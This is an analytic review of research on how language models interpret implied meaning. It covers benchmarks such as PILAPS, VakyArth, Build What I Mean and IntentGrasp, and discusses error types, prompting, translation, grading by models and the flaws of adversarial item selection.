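*PILAPS* labels most of its wrong options by the kind of mistake they represent: a literal error, a wrong hidden meaning, a stray detail of the scene or something irrelevant. On the constructed stories, literal errors make up 79% of the eight models' mistakes in English and 66% in Chinese. On extended dialogue, they make up about half.

People also make literal errors, but these made up a smaller share of people's mistakes than of the models' in all six comparisons on extended dialogue. The gap was widest on Chinese irony, where 76% of the models' errors were literal, compared with 15% of people's. It was narrowest on English maxims, at 65% for the models and 60% for people. The human percentages are based on few mistakes. For example, the 15% is three errors out of 20.

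The pooled figures also mix strong models with very weak ones. Separating out the best one changes the picture:

| Literal share of errors, extended dialogue | All eight models | Gemini 3.5 Flash | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 52% | 47% | 42% |
| Chinese | 47% | 17% | 15% |

Gemini's errors were much like people's. This evidence is only suggestive, because Gemini made just 24 errors in English and 18 in Chinese, and some of these must be errors on the same question with the prompt worded differently. Not all good models err this way. DeepSeek came close to the human average on the Chinese dialogue, but 66% of its errors there were literal interpretations.

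Singh, Kumar and colleagues (2026) found the same tendency in *VakyArth*, a benchmark in four Indian languages. When a question had a clearly literal wrong option, models chose it in 59.1% of their mistakes, compared with the 33.3% expected if they picked among the wrong options at random. The researchers did not test people, so it isn't known whether Indian readers would choose the same wrong options.

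*PILAPS* suggests that literal options may attract models because they resemble the original remark. If so, models choose some literal options by matching words, and might avoid those errors if the options were worded differently.

### What the prompt changes

*PILAPS* also tests two prompts that make the model reason before it answers. One asks it to think step by step. The other, the theory-of-mind prompt, asks what the speaker really thinks, feels or intends. The model then sees the question again, together with its own notes, and picks an option. The table gives accuracy, with the literal share of errors in brackets:

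| | Direct question | Step by step | Theory of mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, constructed | 73.5 (78.9) | 74.6 (80.4) | 76.2 (73.1) |
| Chinese, constructed | 68.8 (66.0) | 68.4 (67.0) | 70.7 (60.4) |
| English, extended | 49.6 (52.4) | 48.3 (54.7) | 52.9 (50.7) |
| Chinese, extended | 47.9 (47.0) | 49.4 (50.9) | 53.8 (46.2) |

In all four rows, step-by-step reasoning raised the share of errors that were literal readings, and the theory-of-mind prompt lowered it. The changes were small, between one and six points. Step-by-step reasoning helped most with the brief yes-or-no questions, where accuracy rose by 5.7 points in English and 3.4 in Chinese.

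The models behind these averages differed widely. Llama 3 8B went from 53% to 58% in English with step-by-step reasoning, while Gemini did slightly worse with either prompt in both languages. Extra instructions may help a model that would otherwise miss the intended meaning, but interfere if it would have identified that meaning anyway.

The theory-of-mind prompt may also reveal part of the answer. Its most successful wording asks what the speaker means "beyond the literal meaning of what is said," which is a strong hint in a test built around remarks that people don't mean literally. Trying such a prompt on the paired stories in Koo and colleagues' Korean test would show whether it only makes models look for hidden meanings everywhere.

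The same doubt applies to a more elaborate method. In *Pragmatic Theories Enhance Understanding of Implied Meanings in LLMs*, Sato, Kawano and Yoshino (2025) put a short summary of Grice's theory into the prompt and told the model to reason accordingly. Another version used Relevance Theory, which holds that listeners expect a remark to tell them something worth the effort of working out. On PragMega, the Gricean prompt beat both a direct question and ordinary step-by-step reasoning for every model, by 3.2 to 9.6 points. In one story, Samantha calls her fiancé innocent and her father replies, "Undoubtedly, as innocent as a saint." GPT-4o missed the sarcasm until the prompt included a theory of pragmatics.

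Sato and colleagues used control prompts to test whether the theories themselves improved scores. Telling models to think in line with graph theory or computational complexity tended to lower their scores. The team also invented theories, including "Distance Primacy Pragmatics," which holds that the meaning of a remark depends mainly on how far apart the speaker and listener are standing. No control did better than the full summaries of the real theories. But when the prompt gave only a theory's name, the invented distance theory often did better than the real ones. The word "pragmatics" alone may be enough of a hint that the obvious answer is wrong.

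Their 520 problems are probably about 104 different questions in five versions each. The set includes 100 problems on deceit, 125 on irony and 95 on maxims, almost exactly five times the numbers that *PILAPS* took from the same source. With 104 questions, a gain of 9.6 points would be about ten questions.

The reasoning discussed so far was requested in the prompt, but many current models also have a built-in reasoning mode, which the *PILAPS* researchers switched off. Kou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Entertain, then Cancel*, tested the effect of this mode by varying only how long each model could think. People who hear "Some boys play" usually conclude that not all of them do. With thinking on, GPT-5 and 30 of 40 open models were less likely to draw this kind of conclusion from "some," "or" or both. Qwen3-32B drew it from "some" 51 percentage points less often.

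The models seem to consider the everyday reading and then reject it after further reasoning. When Kou and colleagues stopped Qwen3-8B after 128 tokens (roughly a hundred words) and made it answer, it chose the everyday reading of "some", which is "some but not all", 37 points more often than without any thinking. When it could think without a limit, it chose that reading 28 points less often. A user who writes "some of the invoices are paid" probably wants help with the rest, but an assistant that reasons that all of them might be paid could overlook the unpaid ones.

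Reasoning mostly improved scores on inferences that depend on context. With it on, Qwen3-8B gained 17.5 points on one set of indirect answers and 10.7 on figurative language. Since *PILAPS* consists mainly of such questions, its scores would more likely rise than fall with reasoning on, though perhaps not by much. On LUDWIG, the source of the brief dialogues in *PILAPS*, Qwen3-8B gained 6.5 points and Qwen3-32B gained 2.5, and neither gain is clearly more than chance. Reasoning also made little difference to the quality of replies in *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (2026), where 31 of 70 comparisons between a Gemini model's replies with and without reasoning were ties.

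### When a translated question tests the translation

If a model does worse in Chinese than in English, the reason may be the model or the translation. *From Polyester Girlfriends to Blind Mice* describes Slovene benchmarks with 405 questions, 300 from MultiPragEval and 105 from PragMega. Some items were rewritten because a literal translation would have lost the joke the model was supposed to understand. In one PragMega story, Mark asks his mother about his new girlfriend, and she says, "This young lady is 100% polyester." In the Slovene version, she says the girl is "playing blind mice," a local expression for pretending. A joke about a French mime who "went quietly" became one about two clowns who lost their jobs and left "without a circus," which in Slovene also means without a fuss.

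MultiPragEval's English questions, which were translated from Korean, were also sometimes so unclear that the Slovene translators had to machine-translate the other language versions to work out what a question meant. In one question, Emily, who lives in the Middle East, spends her vacation at a forest resort in the United States and says, "It was so green." Most English speakers would probably take this as praise, but none of the answer options is that she liked it. One is that she was disappointed to have gone to "a forest beach instead of a beach."

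On the Slovene version of MultiPragEval, 57 volunteers averaged about 85%, while GPT-5 scored 81% with Slovene instructions and 82% with English ones. The two linguists who built the test note that GPT-4 scored 81% on the Korean original in 2024, and wonder whether models have improved much since. But if people average only 85%, a model at 81% has little room left to show progress. On questions where a speaker breaks the maxim of manner, the volunteers averaged only about 67%.

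GPT-5 scored 99% on the Slovene version of PragMega, which has no human baseline. The linguists warn that it may have seen the English originals in training, or may in effect be answering in English, since many questions still resemble the originals. On the MultiPragEval part, GaMS-27B, a model with extra training in Slovene, scored 65%, while Gemma 3, a general model of the same size, scored 75%. This suggests that the test doesn't depend heavily on knowing Slovene, but GaMS builds on an older version of Gemma and is undertrained, according to its developers.

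*PILAPS* adapted its questions more systematically. GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each produced a Chinese version of every constructed question, following instructions to replace names and cultural references. For metaphors, the instructions were to identify the underlying comparison first and then find a natural Chinese way to express it. Annotators scored the versions on fluency, faithfulness to the content and whether the answer options still worked as intended, then revised the best one. They dropped five jokes whose puns would not work in Chinese. For the brief dialogues, GPT-4o produced a single version, which people then checked.

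The ten Chinese speakers answered only the sitcom questions, so nobody knows whether the adapted stories are as easy for Chinese speakers as the originals are for English speakers. Gemini did slightly worse in Chinese than in English on the adapted constructed stories (94.7% compared with 97.5%), but slightly better on the dialogue from a Chinese source (90% compared with 87%). Part of the gap on the constructed stories could come from the adaptation.

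The researchers emphasize the models' country of origin. Over the whole benchmark, the four American models fell from 66% in English to 56% in Chinese, while the four Chinese models rose from 67% to 71%. Three of the American models are Llamas, and they account for almost all of the American drop. They lost about 13 points on average, while Gemini lost less than one. The researchers checked that their result holds when any single model is removed, but with three Llamas in the group, this check can't separate the effect of country from that of model family. They acknowledge the problem and offer the amount of Chinese in the training data as a possible explanation. Only about 8% of Llama 3's training data was multilingual.

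*VakyArth* avoids translation. Four native speakers, one for each language, wrote its 578 questions from scratch in Hindi, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam. In one Punjabi item, a parent says, "once my daughter is married, I will bathe in the Ganga." This expresses relief at having fulfilled a great duty, but all five models interpreted it as a plan to visit the river. In another, an aunt sarcastically greets a latecomer with the words "The VIP has arrived," and all five interpreted it as a warm welcome.

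These two failures mean different things. Anyone who knows that the guest is late can work out that the aunt is being sarcastic, but the remark about the Ganges is a set expression that a listener has to know, like the idioms in the Korean test. Native questions reveal gaps in a model's cultural knowledge that translated ones would miss, but a low score on them doesn't show whether a model lacks that knowledge or the ability to work out what speakers mean.

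Gemma 4 31B scored highest on the multiple-choice questions, with 86%. Sarvam-105B, a much larger model with special training in Indian languages, scored 77%. When the models had to judge whether a statement followed from a remark, contradicted it, or did neither, the best score was 46%. Singh and colleagues give no human baseline for either format, and many of their scores for a single language and phenomenon are based on about ten questions each.

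The researchers wrote the questions in the Latin alphabet, as many Indians do when they type, and then repeated the multiple-choice part in each language's own script, with the same stories, hints and right answers. Average accuracy rose from 70.6% to 76.5%, and Qwen3-32B gained 23 points in Malayalam.

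## Letting the model reply instead of choosing an option

Nearly all the scores so far come from multiple-choice questions, but users' messages don't come with a list of possible meanings. When the timid guest in DRInQ asks "Don't you feel cold?", a model only has to pick "Please close the window" from five options. A host would have to think of that meaning himself, decide whether to close the window or fetch a blanket, and find something suitable to say. A model can answer the test question correctly and still fail at any of these. It could also do the right thing without understanding the hint, like a host who closes the window because he is cold himself.

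Researchers have collected models' answers in five main ways:

| Format | What the model provides | How researchers score it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of each option | The probability it assigns to each candidate sentence | A computer checks which is higher | Requires access to the model's probabilities |
| Multiple choice | A letter or number | A computer compares it with the answer key | Cheap, but the options reveal possible meanings |
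| Explanation | Its own account of what the speaker meant | People or another model grade it | Slow or unreliable grading |
| Reply | What the listener would say next | People or another model rate it or compare it with sample replies | The same, and many different replies may be good |
| Action in a shared task | A move, such as placing a block | A computer checks whether the result is what the speaker wanted | Hard to build, and the score also depends on other skills |

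### Reading the answer off the probabilities

A language model produces text by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), so researchers can test it without asking it anything. They give it "The movie is good" and compute how probable it finds "The movie is not excellent" as a continuation, compared with "The movie is excellent." The probability of a continuation *c* after a sentence *a* is a product over its tokens:

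P(*c* | *a*) = P(*c*₁ | *a*) × P(*c*₂ | *a*, *c*₁) × P(*c*₃ | *a*, *c*₁, *c*₂) × …

People who hear that a movie is good often conclude that it isn't excellent, because the speaker would otherwise have called it excellent. This is a scalar implicature, like the step from "some" to "not all." The hope is that a model which has learned the implicature will prefer the continuation with "not."

The appeal of this method comes from Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence, what a speaker knows about a language, and performance, what the speaker does with it on a given occasion. In 2023, Hu and Levy argued that a language model's probabilities are closer to competence, while its answers to questions about language are performance and may hide that competence. In their tests of grammar and other matters, the probabilities generally gave better results than the answers.

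The result was different for scalar implicature. Cho (2026), in *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested six small models (up to 7 billion parameters) on 60 pairs of words such as "some" and "all" or "warm" and "hot," with 100 sentences for each pair. In almost every condition, the models scored higher when Cho asked them what they could conclude than when Cho compared probabilities. The two measures were also nearly unrelated, with most correlations between 0.10 and 0.25 and some negative.

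Both methods have flaws that could explain much of this. Without a correction for length, the shorter sentence has an advantage, because the continuation with "not" is one word longer and each extra word multiplies the probability by a number below 1. A more basic problem is that people rarely say "The movie is good. The movie is not excellent," even when they mean it, because the first sentence already implies the second. A model could assign the continuation a low probability *because* it has learned the implicature.

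When Cho showed the models both sentences and asked them to choose, the implied meaning was always option 1, so a model that always answered "1" would have scored 100%. Several of the Qwen2 models came close to that, with some of the highest scores in the study, but they treated all 60 pairs alike. That is one of the least human patterns of answers, because people readily conclude "not all" from "some," but much less readily conclude "not hot" from "warm."

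Cho concludes that neither method alone shows whether a model is competent. That seems right, although testing six small models with the options in a fixed order is weak evidence for it. Anyone choosing an assistant can mostly ignore the question, because users only see how the model performs. It matters more to developers, since a model that has the knowledge but doesn't use it may need only a better prompt.

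### Options and explanations

Arai and Ren chose multiple choice for DRInQ because it is cheap, scores vary little between runs, and a wrong answer can be traced to the situation, since nothing else changes. They see it as a complement to tests in which models write their own answers. They also had the models write a justification before choosing. On the hard items, this changed the scores of 11 of the 12 models by three points or less, while GPT-5 Mini rose from 56% to 62%.

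Without options, a model can't guess by elimination, but someone has to grade its reply. The score depends on how strict the grader is, so an open question isn't necessarily harder. In the Korean speech act test, Claude 3 Opus got 90% when it answered in its own words, according to the results table, and 72% when it had to pick a label. Graders may also reward thoroughness, as they probably did when GPT-4 scored higher than people in the study by Bojić and colleagues.

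An explanation is still addressed to an examiner. The guest who feels cold doesn't want to hear that she has made an indirect request.

### Replying to the speaker

In *Is the Pope Catholic?*, Yerukola, Vaduguru and colleagues (2024) had models reply to the speaker instead of choosing an option. They took 85 short stories from the test by Hu, Floyd and colleagues and asked models to write the listener's reply in one sentence. The stories cover indirect speech, irony, broken conversational maxims and metaphor. In one, Annie asks Kelly how many books she plans to read this summer, and Kelly answers with an exaggeration about a million books.

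To score the replies, the team had GPT-4 write two plain versions of each conversation. In one, Kelly says directly that she wants to read a lot, and Annie responds to that. In the other, Kelly really does mean a million books, and Annie responds to that. GPT-4 then decided which of Annie's two responses the model's reply resembled more:

similarity(reply, response to the intended meaning) > similarity(reply, response to the literal meaning)

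If this holds, the reply counts as suitable. With two responses to compare, chance is 50%, and the five models averaged 50 to 55%. They did best on indirect requests and worse than chance on broken maxims. For example, when a character responded to talk of a bad date by remarking on the pleasant day, the models missed that she wanted to change the subject. The models did better on broken maxims when they only had to choose between the intended and the literal meaning.

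All five were open models from 2023 with at most 70 billion parameters, so their scores are dated. The study's design is more useful because it also varied how much help the models got. Mistral 7B scored 60% when it first stated the speaker's intention itself, and 75% when the prompt gave it the true intention and the type of language, such as irony.

Supplying the speaker's meaning in the prompt helps separate two reasons for a bad reply: a model may fail to infer the meaning, or it may infer it and still produce an unsuitable reply. The prompt should have brought Mistral's score close to the maximum if inference was its only problem, and shouldn't have helped if its only problem was finding a suitable reply. The 15-point gain suggests that wrong or missing inferences caused some of the bad replies, though it amounts to only about 13 of the 85 stories.

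The remaining 25% look like failures to use a known intention, but some are probably grading errors. The nine students who checked Mistral's replies agreed with each other 80% of the time, and GPT-4 agreed with them 77% of the time. If their mistakes were independent, a student was right about 89% of the time and GPT-4 about 85%. Even a model that always replied suitably would then have scored only 85%. To find the true share *p* of suitable replies behind the 75%, we can solve

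0.75 = 0.85*p* + 0.15(1 − *p*)

which gives about 86%. So when Mistral knew what the speaker meant, it may have replied badly to about one remark in seven rather than one in four.

The standard for a suitable reply is also debatable. "That's quite an ambitious reading list, Kelly" counts as taking her literally, but a friend who understood the exaggeration might say the same thing. The prompt told models to avoid non-literal language, so they weren't supposed to play along with a joke, even though that is often the best response.

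### Using a model to grade the replies

GPT-4 both wrote the sample responses and graded the results. Researchers increasingly use models as graders because paying people to read thousands of replies is expensive. But a model that is good at writing replies may not be good at judging them, or the other way round.

Sieker and Zarrieß (2026), in *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?*, tested this assumption by giving models the same items in two roles. As a speaker, the model produced a reply or a missing word. As a listener, it judged one. They used three tasks:

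- **False assumptions.** "How old is the current king of France?" assumes that France has a king, and a good reply points out that it doesn't. The actual items were German and mostly about politics.
- **Choice of words.** "A sun is shining" sounds odd because there is only one sun. The model had to choose between words such as "a" and "the," or judge a finished sentence.
- **Deduction.** The model had to complete a conclusion or say whether it followed, which has more to do with logic than with pragmatics.

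The table gives the percent accuracy of some of the 14 models. Only three of them did the task on false assumptions. That task used two sets of items, and its figures here are from the harder set.

| Task | Model | As speaker | As listener |
|---|---|---|---|
| False assumptions | Mistral 7B | 10 | 38 |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | 21 | 43 |
| | GPT-4o | 38 | 63 |
| Choice of words | Mistral 7B | 60 | 96 |
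| | GPT-4o | 67 | 92 |
| | GPT-4.1 | 97 | 99 |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 82 |
| | GPT-5 | 100 | 86 |

Sieker and Zarrieß emphasize that most models did better as listeners than as speakers, but the comparison is uneven for false assumptions. The listener chose among three labels, so guessing would score about 33%, while the speaker had no labels to choose from. Mistral's 38% as a listener is therefore little evidence that it can judge false assumptions at all. The comparison is fairer for word choice, where both roles had two options, and there GPT-4o was much better at judging. Models tended to write "a" where "the" was needed, perhaps because "a" had appeared earlier in the text, but they identified the mistake in a finished sentence.

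GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 show the opposite pattern, always choosing the right word but misjudging about one sentence in six. The model that chooses words best is therefore not necessarily the best one to use for grading.

DRInQ's figures for GPT-4o, which wrote the situations, are weak evidence that models produce language better than they understand it. Arai and Ren conclude that models can write convincing situations for an implied meaning but often can't recover the meaning afterwards. Over the full set, people's reading matched the meaning GPT-4o had been writing for in 67% of cases, whereas GPT-4o later picked people's reading in 82%. The first figure was 81%, about as high as the second, before the deliberate selection of hard items lowered it.

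When GPT-4o judged a false assumption correctly as a listener, it had also replied well to it as a speaker 61% of the time, compared with only 5% when it misjudged the assumption. This is the most worrying result for anyone planning to use a model as a grader. If a grader goes wrong mainly where it would have replied badly itself, it will tend to miss the mistakes of models that resemble it.

People should also grade a sample of the replies for each new task. The comparison should show separately how many good replies the grader accepts and how many bad ones it rejects, because overall agreement can hide a useless grader. If 90% of an assistant's replies are suitable, a grader that approves everything will agree with people 90% of the time and never catch a literal error.

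Telling the grader what the speaker meant, as Yerukola and colleagues did, should help but doesn't guarantee accurate grades. Sieker and Zarrieß also told their listeners what the false assumption was, but GPT-4o matched people's labels on only 63% of the harder set and 78% of the easier one. Formatting errors can also lower a grader's score. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 5% as a judge of deductions because it hardly ever answered in the required format. The study didn't include implicature, so these gaps may be larger or smaller for hints and irony.

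### Asking people which reply they prefer

The alternative is to let people rate the replies, as Hota and Jokinen (2025) did in *Implicature in Interaction*. They wrote 30 messages of the kind people send to chatbots and divided them into three types by what the user implicitly wants. Some users want information. Others want guidance, like someone who writes that their laptop is slow and keeps crashing. The rest mainly want to express something, such as relief, and expect the assistant to acknowledge it.

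Five models answered each message with and without a hint about its type. For a request for guidance, the hint was that the user wanted help with a task and that the reply should give practical steps. Then 84 people rated the replies for relevance and quality on a scale from 1 to 5, without knowing which had been written with a hint. Replies written with a hint got higher ratings on both. For most types of message the gain was between 0.2 and 0.4 points, but the quality rating of replies to people who wanted information changed by only 0.07 points.

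In a second experiment, 29 other people compared pairs of replies and preferred the one with the hint 67.6% of the time. The ten pairs came from cases where ratings had differed by more than two points, so this figure doesn't measure a general preference. Randomly selected pairs would probably have produced a result closer to 50%.

More importantly, the researchers told the models what type of message they were answering. The experiment shows that people like replies better when the model has been told what kind of response the user wants, which fits Mistral's improvement when it was given the speaker's intention. It doesn't show that an assistant could work this out alone. The experiment also had no control with a wrong or irrelevant hint, so part of the gain may come from having any extra instruction about what a good reply contains.

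Hota and Jokinen separately tested whether models could identify the type themselves, by comparing the models' labels with the most common label among 51 people. GPT-4o agreed on 26 of the 30 messages and GPT-3.5 on only 10, which is what guessing would give. With GPT-4o's labels, the hints would help overall unless a wrong hint did at least 6.5 times as much harm as a right one did good. With GPT-3.5's labels, they would stop helping overall if a wrong hint did just half as much harm as a right one did good. Some messages may have no right hint, since the most common label for the most ambiguous message got just 43% of the votes.

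### Build What I Mean

Grading is much easier if the reply is an action that either achieves what the speaker wanted or doesn't. Such tests used to be rare. In 2024, Robrecht, Sieker and colleagues separated phenomena that can be studied in a text, such as implicature, from those that depend on people interacting, such as repairing a misunderstanding. Their paper, *Towards an Analysis of Discourse and Interactional Pragmatic Reasoning Capabilities*, noted that researchers lacked tools for testing language models on the interactive kind.

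In *When Contextual Inference Fails*, Bila, Naszádi and colleagues (2026) test models with a building game called Build What I Mean. A speaker gives instructions for placing colored blocks on a grid, and the model answers with the color and coordinates of every block. Some instructions leave out the color or the number of blocks. For example, the speaker might ask for a stack of three blue blocks and then for "two blocks" to its left. People naturally assume that a missing color is the same as before, and that a new stack with no number given is as high as the last one.

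The model plays with two speakers. Pragmatic Pia leaves something out only when this assumption is right, while Literal Lisa also does so when it is wrong. Each gives 20 instructions, 8 complete and 12 with a gap. For Lisa, the assumption is wrong in 8 of those 12. After each turn the model sees the structure the speaker wanted, so it can learn whom to trust. It should learn that it can rely on what Lisa says but often not on what she seems to imply.

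A correct structure earns 10 points and a wrong one costs 10. The model may ask one question per instruction, which costs 5 points and always gets a correct answer. Suppose the natural assumption is right with probability *p*. Then the expected points are

- without asking: 10*p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 20*p* − 10
- after asking: 10 − 5 = 5

so asking pays when *p* is below 75%. This is the earlier rule of thumb for when an assistant should ask, with 20 points as the damage from a wrong guess and 5 as the nuisance of a question. With Pia *p* is 100%, so a question wastes 5 points. With Lisa it is 33%, and guessing loses 3.3 points on average while asking gains 5.

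Bila and colleagues report how often three models asked and how many structures they got right. From this one can work out their points per session of 40 instructions and compare them with some simple strategies, assuming that a player who uses one builds without mistakes:

| | Questions to Pia | Questions to Lisa | Correct structures | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Ask Lisa about every gap, never ask Pia* | 0 | 12 | 100% | 340 |
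| *Ask about every gap* | 12 | 12 | 100% | 280 |
| *Never ask, always make the natural assumption* | 0 | 0 | 80% | 240 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.5 | 9.5 | 89.4% | 225 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.25 | 0 | 73.1% | 184 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.75 | 12 | 85.6% | 166 |

A player can't quite match the best strategy, because they first have to find out that Lisa is unreliable. But all three models also did worse than a player who never asks and never learns anything about either speaker.

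The models lost points in different ways. GPT-5.1 asked only one question in 160 instructions. Gemini asked about almost every gap, including Pia's, and got correct answers, but it still built nearly six wrong structures per session. Since it didn't have to guess what the speaker meant, those mistakes must have come from using the answers or placing the blocks. An action score therefore measures other skills along with pragmatic competence. Claude asked both speakers about most of the gaps and made the fewest mistakes.

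In another version of the game, the models couldn't ask questions but rated their confidence in each structure from 1 to 4. For complete instructions, the ratings were high with both speakers. For instructions with a gap, GPT-5.1's ratings were 0.6 points lower with Lisa than with Pia, Gemini's 0.3 and Claude's 0.1. GPT-5.1's ratings thus distinguished the two speakers best, although it hardly ever asked questions when it could. A multiple-choice question about Lisa's reliability might have made it look like the best partner of the three, though its behavior in the game was far from the best.

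A model's strategy can also change with the penalty for asking. In a pilot with no penalty for questions, models asked about almost every gap. A developer could probably change how often a model asks by describing the penalty differently, including for agents that work with a user's files and tools. Real users don't say how much they mind being asked, so an assistant has to estimate that too.

Bila and colleagues write that people were sensitive to the difference between the speakers in a way the models were not. This is plausible, since Mayn's earlier dissertation also found that people quickly adapt their interpretations to a particular speaker, though some do so more than others. But the figures for questions are weak evidence. They come from 40 people who played the version with ratings, where nobody answered the questions they typed and they lost no points for asking. They asked questions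 about 37% of Lisa's instructions and 27.5% of Pia's, while Claude asked about 47.5% and 42.5%. The gap between the two speakers is smaller for Claude, but Claude asked only 72 questions in four sessions, 38 to Lisa and 34 to Pia, which is too few to establish that it adapts less than people do.

The 40 were also only half of the sample, and the other half never asked anything, much like GPT-5.1. Nobody has yet let people play for points with a speaker who answers, so we don't know whether people would beat the player who never asks.

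## Measuring intent with labels and with reworded requests

A building game tests whether a model does what a speaker wants, but only with colored blocks. Two projects published in 2026 tried to measure models' understanding of intent more generally. One has models pick the intent behind a text from a list, and the other rewords a request many times and checks whether the answers change when they shouldn't.

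### Picking the intent from a list

*IntentGrasp* (Yin, Li and Carenini, 2026) combines 49 existing datasets whose creators had labeled each text with an intent. Many come from customer service and voice assistants, where software has to sort a message like "My card has stopped working" into a category before it can respond. Others cover more than user intent. In the datasets on scientific papers, for example, the intent is the writer's reason for citing another paper or revising a sentence. Only 44% of the benchmark's questions are about single queries, and the rest are about dialogues or longer pieces of writing.

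The original labels were often too short to make sense outside their dataset. One label for citations was just "uses," which Yin and colleagues rewrote as "To use data, methods, etc., from the cited paper." They rewrote about 2,000 labels this way and turned every text into a multiple-choice question with up to ten options. The wrong options are other intents drawn at random from the same dataset.

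Some questions have several right answers, so the score for each question is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

where precision is the share of the model's choices that are right and recall is the share of the right options that it chose. A model that picks the one right option and also a wrong one gets 0.67.

The full set has 12,909 questions in 12 domains, and the hard set has 470. Yin and colleagues tested 20 models, including some of the best available in May 2026, which newer versions have since replaced. None reached 60% on the full set or 25% on the hard set:

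| | Full set | Hard set | Used to select the hard set? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.7 | 21.5 | No |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 57.3 | 16.6 | No |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 55.4 | 24.7 | No |
| GPT-5.4 | 50.7 | 11.7 | No |
| Gemma 4 31B | 49.4 | 3.0 | Yes |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 43.9 | 4.1 | Yes |
| People (estimate) | 81.1 | 83.3 | |

On the hard set, 17 of the 20 models scored below 15.2%, which is odd because a model that understood nothing could get that score by guessing at random.

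### Why 17 models did worse than guessing

Seventeen models scored below chance, mainly because of how Yin and colleagues chose the questions. They ran 11 open models on the full set, kept the questions that all 11 got wrong on the first run, and then removed some questions from the larger domains. Those 11 models were bound to do badly on the remaining questions, and all of them are among the 17. The other six, including GPT-5.4, were not used to select questions, but language models tend to make similar mistakes.

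Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, studied this kind of selection with 18 older models. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, most models scored 80 to 90%. When the researchers removed the questions that were easy for a strong model, no model scored above 45%. The ranking of models also became unstable, and models closely related to the model used for filtering did especially badly.

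IntentGrasp shows a similar pattern. Gemma 4 31B nearly matches GPT-5.4 on the full set but gets only a quarter of GPT-5.4's score on the hard set. Most of that gap is probably because Gemma helped select the questions and GPT-5.4 didn't. Among the models not used in the selection, Gemini 3 Flash overtakes the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro on the hard set.

Selection can't fully explain this, though. If the 11 models had made unrelated mistakes, their average scores imply that only about 75 of the 12,909 questions would have been missed by all of them. At least 470 were, so something about these questions must lead different models to the same result.

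Yin and colleagues ran the hard set again with the options in three different orders, and the open models scored between 2.7% and 8.9%. A model that had guessed wrong the first time would have risen to about 15%, so these models must have favored particular wrong options instead of guessing. That could happen because they misunderstood the text or because the answer key is wrong or arbitrary.

### Nobody gave the questions to people

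A human baseline would help decide between these explanations, but the 81.1% isn't one. Yin and colleagues estimated it from how well the original annotators agreed with each other. Only 20 of the 49 datasets, with about 40% of the questions, have a figure. The figures also measure different things. Several are agreement coefficients that already correct for chance agreement, one is a model's accuracy, and a dataset labeled by a single expert counts as 100%.

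The estimate is even higher for the hard set, at 83.3%. It assumes that people agree about the hard questions as often as about the rest of the dataset, which is unlikely. Phang and colleagues found that selecting items that models get wrong yields a disproportionate number on which annotators disagree.

Annotators of HINT3, one of the e-commerce datasets, disagreed on about 24% of items. IntentGrasp uses 216 questions from HINT3, including at least 50 (23%) that all 11 open models got wrong. These could be almost exactly the questions that people couldn't agree on. Asking a few dozen people to answer the 470 questions would be enough to check this.

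### Misunderstanding or unfamiliar labels?

People can fully understand a message and still label it differently. *Multi-View Zero-Shot Open Intent Induction from Dialogues* (2023) gives an example from a set of banking conversations in which a customer asks to close a savings account and transfer the balance to a checking account. Both "close bank account" and "internal fund transfer" fit the request. *Efficient Intent Detection with Dual Sentence Encoders* (2020), which introduced Banking77, one of IntentGrasp's sources, acknowledges that some of the dataset's 77 intents partially overlap. *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* (2024) mentions criticism that some of Banking77's labels are inaccurate.

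Overlap between labels does little harm when a dataset has many labels. A Banking77 question has nine wrong options drawn from 76, so a given overlapping label appears only about 12% of the time. But if a dataset has ten labels or fewer, every question lists all of them, including any that overlap. Questions in the hard set have fewer options on average than those in the full set (7.1 compared with 8.1), so the hard set probably draws more heavily on datasets with few labels.

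Models do well at this kind of task when the categories are clear. In *RuleChef* (2026), the open model Kimi-K2-Instruct correctly sorted over 98% of 200 Banking77 queries into 25 categories. Only 8 of the 470 hard questions come from Banking77, while 50 come from a dataset about replies to people in distress or other emotional situations. If someone answers bad news with "Oh no, are you all right?", the reply both asks a question and expresses sympathy, and the annotation guidelines determine which counts as its intent.

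The key may also contain plain mistakes. Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, looked at cases where a group of language models contradicted a dataset's label with more than 95% confidence. In over two thirds of them, experts decided the original label was wrong. The datasets labeled whether one text is factually consistent with another, so the proportion may differ for intent labels. But the result shows that confident disagreement from several models is a good reason to recheck a label before calling the models wrong.

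### What training on the labels changed

Yin and colleagues also trained two small models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, on about 263,000 labeled examples from the same sources. Training raised Qwen3-4B's score on the full set from 38.1% to 70.5%, about 11 points above Gemini 3.1 Pro. Its score on the hard set rose from 3.6% to 32.5%. Asking the untrained model to analyze the intent before answering raised its full-set score by only three points.

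It is hard to believe that a model with 4 billion parameters came to understand people better than Gemini 3.1 Pro does. A more plausible explanation is that it learned how these particular datasets use their labels, including which labels are common. Yin and colleagues ran an experiment that helps to test this, in which they left one domain out of the training and then tested the model on that domain. These are Qwen3-4B's scores on the full set:

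| Domain | Untrained | Trained on the other 11 domains | Trained on all 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 53.6 | 77.8 | 86.9 |
| Coronavirus | 37.7 | 53.1 | 72.3 |
| Daily life | 50.3 | 55.1 | 87.7 |
| Writing | 23.9 | 24.6 | 54.4 |
| Empathetic response | 18.5 | 19.4 | 68.8 |
| Average of all 12 | 31.4 | 37.6 | 57.5 |

Training on all the domains added 26 points on average, but training on all except the one being tested added only 6. For empathetic responses, training to recognize intent in 11 other domains added one point, while examples with the domain's own labels added about 50. If the model had mainly learned to understand people better, much more of the gain should have carried over from one domain to another.

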